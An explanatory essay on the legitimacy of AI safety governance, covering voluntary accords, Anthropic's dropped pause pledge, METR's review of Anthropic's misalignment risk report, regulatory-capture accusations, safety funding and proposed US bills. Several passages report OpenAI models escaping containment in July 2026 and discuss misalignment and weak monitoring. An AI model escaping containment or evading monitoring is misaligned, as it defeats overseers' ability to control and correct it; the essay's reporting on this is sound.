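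Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord on advanced AI with the heads of six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

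The accord leaves room for federal legislation later, but Trump has shown little interest in it. He wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. An elected president's signature gives the accord a little input legitimacy that a company's own policy lacks. But Congress did not vote on it and no court can enforce it, so the companies still decide whether to comply.

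Trump's approach does not seem to have reassured many people. In a Reuters-Ipsos poll in November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question covered everything he had done on AI, so the result is only weak evidence of what voters think about voluntary safeguards.

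### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A voluntary system depends on companies keeping their promises even when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic's original policy required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

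The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces the Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in competition than in safety. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

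Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the strictest safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It considered doing this but decided that loose definitions would defeat the purpose of the policy. Defenders can fairly say that openly retreating from the pledge was more honest.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to believe the company had bound itself to pause, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the episode as a question of trust, because other people may have relied on the promise.

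Anthropic had made smaller changes before this one. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first put its security standard into effect, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to guard against. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that can tighten a rule within weeks can also loosen it just before it becomes burdensome.

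Anthropic handled the transparency side of throughput legitimacy well by publishing its reasons and keeping every version of the policy online. Accountability was much weaker, because nobody outside the company could block the change. On output legitimacy, the company may be right that pausing alone would have made the world less safe, but nobody can test that claim, so the public has to rely on the judgement of a company that stood to lose a great deal of money by pausing.

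### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of the August Risk Report is a rarer kind of evidence, an outsider's judgement of whether a company's safety argument is sound. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to how it trains its models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

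This is only limited support for the argument from results. If the models were safe mostly because they were weak, their safety record is little evidence of how well the company would manage stronger ones.

The review does more for throughput legitimacy. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, yet METR published its criticism without redactions and without changing its conclusions. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

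But the process depended on Anthropic's permission. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A company with more to hide could have used the veto, and people who doubt AI companies' honesty have little reason to assume that the next company won't use it.

METR had wider access for a second review, published in November, on the danger of AI automating research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. However, it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR can publish that disagreement, but under Anthropic's policy the company still decides whether its models have crossed the threshold.

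## The case that company-led safety is self-interest

METR could check Anthropic's safety claims only because Anthropic let it. People who distrust company-led safety see this as typical. They think AI companies choose the rules, the reviewers and even which dangers are worth discussing to suit their business.

The critics on the right think AI companies want strict safety laws because such laws would cripple smaller competitors. Those on the left think the companies talk about human extinction to escape laws against the harm they already do. The companies' lobbying is a useful test of both theories because they lead critics to expect nearly opposite things.

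### How an industry can gain from regulation

Theories of regulatory capture usually start from *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies cannot force people to do things but the state can, so an industry with political influence can ask it for subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products or limits on new competitors. Subsidies are less useful than they look because they attract new companies that take a share of the money, whereas limits on entry keep those companies out.

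Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the 1930s let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Stigler thought informed voters would reject such favours in a direct vote. But keeping track of every rule takes voters far more time than it is worth, so they leave the details to representatives.

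The economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation of why such rules are popular. When he reviewed proposed federal rules for the US government in the 1970s, he expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but found that some feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies whose competitors would suffer most from the rules.

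Safety rules can hurt competitors even when they apply to every company, because much of the cost of compliance is the same regardless of a company's size. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on tests, security and paperwork. The figures in this table are invented.

| $ million a year (invented figures) | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,000 | 100 |
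| Profit before the law | 1,500 | 15 |
| Cost of compliance | 20 | 20 |
| Profit after the law | 1,480 | −5 |

The law costs the large developer 0.2% of its sales and the small one 20%. The small developer loses money, so it closes. If all its customers move to the large developer, which keeps 30% of the extra $100 million in sales as profit, the large developer's profit rises to $1,510 million, $10 million more than with no law.

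An exemption for developers with sales below $500 million reverses this result. The small developer keeps its $15 million profit and its customers, and the large one loses $20 million a year.

Real safety rules have also hurt small companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can afford the tests American law requires for new medicines far more easily than small ones can, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. Both sets of rules may have made people safer, so harm to small companies does not prove that an industry wrote a rule for its own benefit.

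Stigler's theory also has exceptions, some of them in his own article. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they used, but the largest only 3.8%, because small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market. A ProMarket article marking the theory's fiftieth anniversary lists five weaknesses, the first being that "Stigler overclaims".

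*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of capture, counting a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying for a good law isn't capture, but successfully lobbying against having any law at all may be a serious case of it.

### The accusation from the right and from open-source developers

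On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. This closely fits what Stigler described, because nobody could enter the top of the market without the government's permission. But Altman also said that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, and support for an agency was not limited to the industry. Gary Marcus, a retired professor and frequent critic of AI companies, testified alongside Altman and an IBM executive, and he also wanted an agency, with the power to recall products (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

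Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, responded that June in Yandle's terms. He called sincere safety campaigners Baptists and some AI executives bootleggers. He argued that these executives wanted a cartel of "A.I. vendors protected from new startup and open source competition" (Fortune, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, 2023). He thought everyone should build AI as fast as they could.

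Open-source developers also worry about laws that would require developers to control every copy of their models, or make them liable for what strangers do with those copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it and switch it off, but a developer that releases an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Such laws would therefore be expensive for OpenAI but could make open release impossible.

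In October 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. He called the regulator that Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted that models would queue for approval while China raced ahead.

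Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. A company trying to crush startups would be foolish to propose that. The exemption doesn't cover a competitor with revenue of $600 million, which is a more serious threat to Anthropic than a startup. But a rule that costs such a competitor $20 million a year would take only about 3% of its revenue, far less than it would need to spend on computing power to catch up.

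In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor accepts that large companies comply with rules more easily, but thinks Sacks draws the wrong conclusion. San Francisco's food safety rules probably suit the big chains, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to eat in them if nobody inspected the kitchens.

Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors with business interests of their own, and Sacks has started a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including Andreessen's, because they seem to serve the accuser's interests.

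The same suspicion could apply to almost everyone in the debate. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares proposals that three executives made in July 2026:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open models, which give more people a reason to buy his company's chips.
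- Amodei wanted compulsory safety tests, together with limits on chip sales and on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers.

Amodei's and Huang's proposals conflict, though each would help its author's company. An executive's interests may explain why he makes a proposal, but a legislator cannot judge from them which proposal is right.

### The accusation from the left

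Many critics on the left think warnings about extinction work as advertising. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warnings also draw attention away from people AI already harms, for example through biased decisions, fake pornography or low-paid work labelling data.

The best-known advocates of this view are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she and Bender co-wrote on the dangers of language models. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. The AI Now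 Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, similarly argues that companies use the promise of human-level AI to make their growth look inevitable and to put off questions about what their products do now.

An essay in the science magazine Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why AI companies warn about their own technology. One of its answers is that warning about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with present harms. Some scientists also saw the hypothetical threat as a distraction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday.

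People on the right have also taken up this argument. In September 2026, Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, borrowed from the philosopher Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru. Torres thinks that AI companies and the people who warn of extinction share one vision of the future and disagree only over details. Petti concluded that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". Gebru and her co-authors had concluded nearly the opposite, that governments should regulate the companies more.

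Warnings of extinction may be poor advertising. Kahn reports that in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. The warnings could still impress investors while frightening voters, and Anthropic had no trouble raising money. But it would be strange for a company to run a marketing campaign that feeds opposition to its own data centres.

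The claim that the danger is imaginary has also become harder to defend. The Undark essay argued that there was "no obvious path" from existing models to one that could escape every effort to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did escape containment, although the incident was far from human extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested part of the charge of distraction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone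 then rated various risks.

People who had just read about extinction did not consistently report less worry about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, though they should have if the critics were right.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | up 0.28 | up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | up 0.18 | up 0.12, not significant after correction |
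| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | up 0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | up 0.36, not significant after correction | up 0.07, not significant |

The correction accounts for how many effects Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some will look real by chance. The drop in the impact rating is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur when they repeated the test with 4,800 new participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

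These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about legislators and donors, the people critics worry about most. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction cannot spend it on studying biased hiring software. Both groups could therefore neglect present harms even if public concern stayed the same. The experiments also measured reactions immediately after people read the headlines, so they cannot show the effects of years of such coverage.

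### What the companies have lobbied for

Two California bills are the clearest record of what AI companies do when safety rules might become law. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut their models down, and let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm.

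OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a lighter bill that relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that California could develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Neither OpenAI nor Meta endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed certain federal or European arrangements. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI laws risked violating the US Constitution, and technology trade groups lobbied against the bill.

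Sacks's theory fits SB 1047 badly. If the largest developers wanted expensive rules to keep competitors out, they should have welcomed the bill, but three of them fought it. The theory fits SB 53 a little better, since Anthropic supported a law that mostly required things it was already doing. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to put their existing practices into law so that competitors have to spend money to match them. But Anthropic can't have gained much of an advantage from SB 53, because its main competitors already had safety frameworks and the law exempted smaller companies from its main duties.

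Interviews with policy experts support the same conclusion. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people in government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on the use of regulation against competitors, and two of these experts doubted that the concern applied. One said the idea made no sense when training a single model could cost a billion dollars.

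The experts were more worried about subtler forms of influence. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. The interviewers had shown experts a list of such channels, which may have made some come up more often.

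Some experts cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of agenda-setting. Defenders of company-led safety see it as a success that later laws built on these policies, but the experts worried that companies had decided what regulation would look like before any legislature debated it. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful, and most of their experts did not think AI companies had already captured US policy.

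The interviews are now nearly three years old, but later work partly supports them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 ways AI companies influence regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. That is an argument against regulation, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to get more of it. The study does not measure how often these tactics change a law.

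In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments that companies, universities and others had sent to US agencies about AI rules. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. They should have supplied the most if they were overwhelming regulators with technical information, as the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued companies can. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let companies capture an agency. But companies also have private meetings, which leave no such record, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

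The left's suspicion that companies prefer weak rules therefore has more support than the right's suspicion that they want strict ones. But this doesn't show that companies warn about extinction to get weak rules. Meta fought SB 1047 while one of its best-known scientists, Yann LeCun, was dismissing fears of extinction, so a company can oppose safety rules without warning about extinction.

### Who pays for AI safety

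In 2026 some critics on the right shifted their criticism from AI companies to the organisations that check them. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes evaluators, donors, safety groups and journalists as one network of unelected overseers. It argues that evaluators publicise alarming incidents, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting public fear creates demand for more evaluators. It singles out METR, which it calls Anthropic's favoured evaluator, and objects to proposed laws that would place such evaluators inside AI companies.

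Much of the money for AI safety comes from a small group of donors with ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. He and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

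Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky later moved to Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy.

The same money reaches people who advise governments and inform the public. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, for work that included AI. It has also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows work on technology policy in Congress and federal agencies. *A guide to the AI tribes* discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where the guide's author, Justen, works.

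Some donors have no such tie to Anthropic or OpenAI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute digital coins worth about $665 million at the time. The institute has since campaigned to stop the leading companies from building superintelligence.

These grants and investments create a conflict of interest, because a donor who owns part of Anthropic can profit from a law that favours it. They probably also influence which ideas get attention, since donors can give jobs and fellowships to people who already agree with them. One of Wei's interviewees said the same about industry money in universities, which often supports sympathetic academics "rather than paying them to change their view".

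The grants do not show that evaluators alter their findings to please donors. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, which would be unlikely if it were trying to protect its donors' investments. Industry also spends money on AI policy in Washington, where it employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms have a reason to warn people about fires, and the danger is real. But motive matters more when listeners can't check the claim themselves. Anyone can look up how many houses burned down last year, but few people can judge whether a future AI model will escape human control, so it is reasonable to give less weight to the word of someone who gains from being believed.

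Many people who give the same warning have little to gain from the companies' success. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that AI could escape human control and that governments should regulate it strictly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, supported SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta were fighting it. He now runs a non-profit research group with money from some of the donors described above, so he has ties to them, but he doesn't depend on an AI company's sales. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to make his warning. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Some of those researchers work for AI companies, but the worry extends beyond the executives whom the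 public distrusts.

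## The case that distrust calls for binding public rules

A person can believe an AI company's warning and still not want that company to decide what to do about it. Supporters of binding rules argue that whoever profits from a risk should not judge how much of it other people must bear. The Democratic congresswoman Sara Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office.

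The conflict of interest exists even if executives are honest. Suppose a company expects to earn $5 billion from a new model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage (these figures are invented). The expected damage is $20 billion, four times the earnings, so releasing the model is a bad bet for the world. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and its shareholders gain on average from the release. Executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they collect far more of the profit than anyone else.

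All of this would apply even to a company that everyone trusted. Distrust matters because people who trusted the executives could expect them to give up the $5 billion anyway, and most people don't expect that. Promises don't help much if companies can withdraw them. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (September 2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up. That was an exaggeration, since OpenAI had paused some training in August, but Anthropic had dropped its pledge.

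Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, draws a lesson from social media, where Congress did little and companies regulated themselves. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the companies' own calls for regulation and likes the idea of independent monitors inside them. He wants a law requiring every company to accept monitors, including those that would never volunteer.

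The British public seems to agree that promises are not enough. The essay *Artificial Debates* cites a survey of nearly 3,000 adults in which 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% were confident in voluntary industry guidelines.

### What supporters of binding rules fear

Safety campaigners mainly fear a catastrophe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which concerns AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories want to prohibit the development of such systems until most scientists agree that developers can build them safely and control them, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires input legitimacy, because the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it was safe. The 30-word demand does not specify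 who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would measure public buy-in.

Silicon Valley ignored the institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the new petition, which called for a ban instead, attracted over 50,000 signatures.

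Left populists worry more about who holds power over AI and who gains from it. In *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics, Gage (2026) summarises their belief as "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". When Sanders and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new data centres in March 2026, Sanders objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy and democracy, his office reported in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of immigration officers using AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. All of these harms can happen while people still control AI, so left populists' fears extend beyond the loss of control that worries safety campaigners.

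Sanders now holds both fears. In August 2026 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and urged them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026).

On the populist right, the objection is also moral and often religious. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, has given the writer Joe Allen a regular place on his show, *War Room*, and wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen sees transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, as the creed of an unelected elite. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has attacked it in similar terms. No safety test could fully answer this objection, because an AI system could pass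 every test and still serve a project that these critics think degrades human beings.

Bannon signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the two scientists among the first signatories. A short explanation published with the statement mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security and human extinction, so each group could find its own fear there without having to accept the others' reasons.

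### Where their demands meet and part

They agree most clearly in demanding a halt to superintelligence, but they could easily disagree about the details. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition that could end one day, while Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want a permanent one. When they announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

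The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than the *Statement* does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a literal reading of the definition could include models already on sale. Someone who signed the *Statement* to prevent a future danger might not want to destroy a model that millions of people use at work.

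Local opposition to data centres comes from both left and right. Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina have temporarily banned building them, and at least 11 states were considering similar policies by March 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Local voters also sided against data centres in nearly every ballot measure on them in November. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction nationwide until Congress passed rules for AI. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, which should make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

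A national halt would probably slow the training of larger models by limiting the supply of computing power, but it would not make existing models safer. Local bans do even less for safety, since a company can build in the next county. A resident who objects to higher electricity bills might be satisfied if the company paid for its own power station, but a safety campaigner would not be.

Public ownership divides the groups more sharply. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez aims to share AI companies' gains with the public, but it stops short of public ownership. A 2025 bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal lists nationalisation as an option for "preventing or managing" superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously. The institute, known as MIRI,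 is a safety group that wants to stop superintelligence from being built.

A left populist could see public ownership as solving much of the problem, because the profits and the power would no longer belong to a few billionaires. A safety campaigner would see a government laboratory that loses control of its AI as just as dangerous as a private one, and a right populist who distrusts the federal government might see it as worse.

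Liability is easier to agree on because it lets injured people sue without waiting for a new agency to act. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The threat of damages could make a company more careful about deepfakes or break-ins. Liability works badly for catastrophes, because an extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $20 trillion of damage.

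Safety campaigners therefore tend to want rules that apply before a disaster, such as licensing. The bill by Hawley and Blumenthal comes close to licensing. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

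Populists on the left and right have some reason to be wary of licences, which can keep out new competitors and leave AI under the control of the companies they already distrust. People who fear a catastrophe may accept this drawback, since a few companies are easier to inspect than hundreds.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would run the tests and what a company would need before releasing a model.

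| Act | Sponsors | Who tests models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Government must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

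The difference between approving and blocking matters most when the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, a model would stay off the market until officials approved it. Under a power to block, a company could release its model unless officials stopped it, and the officials might have to defend their decision. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version of FRONTIER let a developer challenge an emergency order at a hearing where the commerce secretary had to justify it. MONITOR's licence therefore suits people who think companies should have to show that a model is safe, while FRONTIER's emergency order suits people who worry more about officials abusing their power.

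Of the three bills, SAFE AI would give companies the least control over testing. Its government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so they could examine a research model like the one that escaped at OpenAI in July. Americans might still prefer the testers in the other two bills, because in Navigator's October poll more people trusted independent experts than a new federal agency. Those testers' independence would depend heavily on who chose and paid them, since an evaluator that competes for contracts from AI companies has a reason to be lenient.

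SAFE AI would also be the first of these laws to deal directly with the speed of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. They also point out that the bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost at once.

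None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, though a June draft of FRONTIER would have. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, complained that the draft did "not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards", ArcaMax reported. Trahan narrowed the override in July, in a bipartisan bill she led with the Republican Jay Obernolte. He has not formally joined the latest version, but she says they are still talking.

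Companies can also try to shape binding law while legislators are drafting it. In October a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A binding law can therefore still suit the companies it binds, so people who distrust those companies have reason to care who writes it.

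### Distrust of the government

Most Americans doubt that the government would regulate AI well, so a public regulator would also face distrust from the start. Supporters of binding rules can reply that people distrust regulators and AI companies for different reasons. Officials may be slow or ignorant, but they don't earn more when a model goes on sale, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint them.

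This reply is only partly convincing. Governments want AI for their armies and economies, so they too gain when companies move fast. All three bills would place the regulator in a department whose head serves the president. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September 2026, then signed a voluntary accord with company leaders later that month. A commerce secretary who shared his view might never use the power to block a model, while one who wanted to punish a company for its politics might use it too readily.

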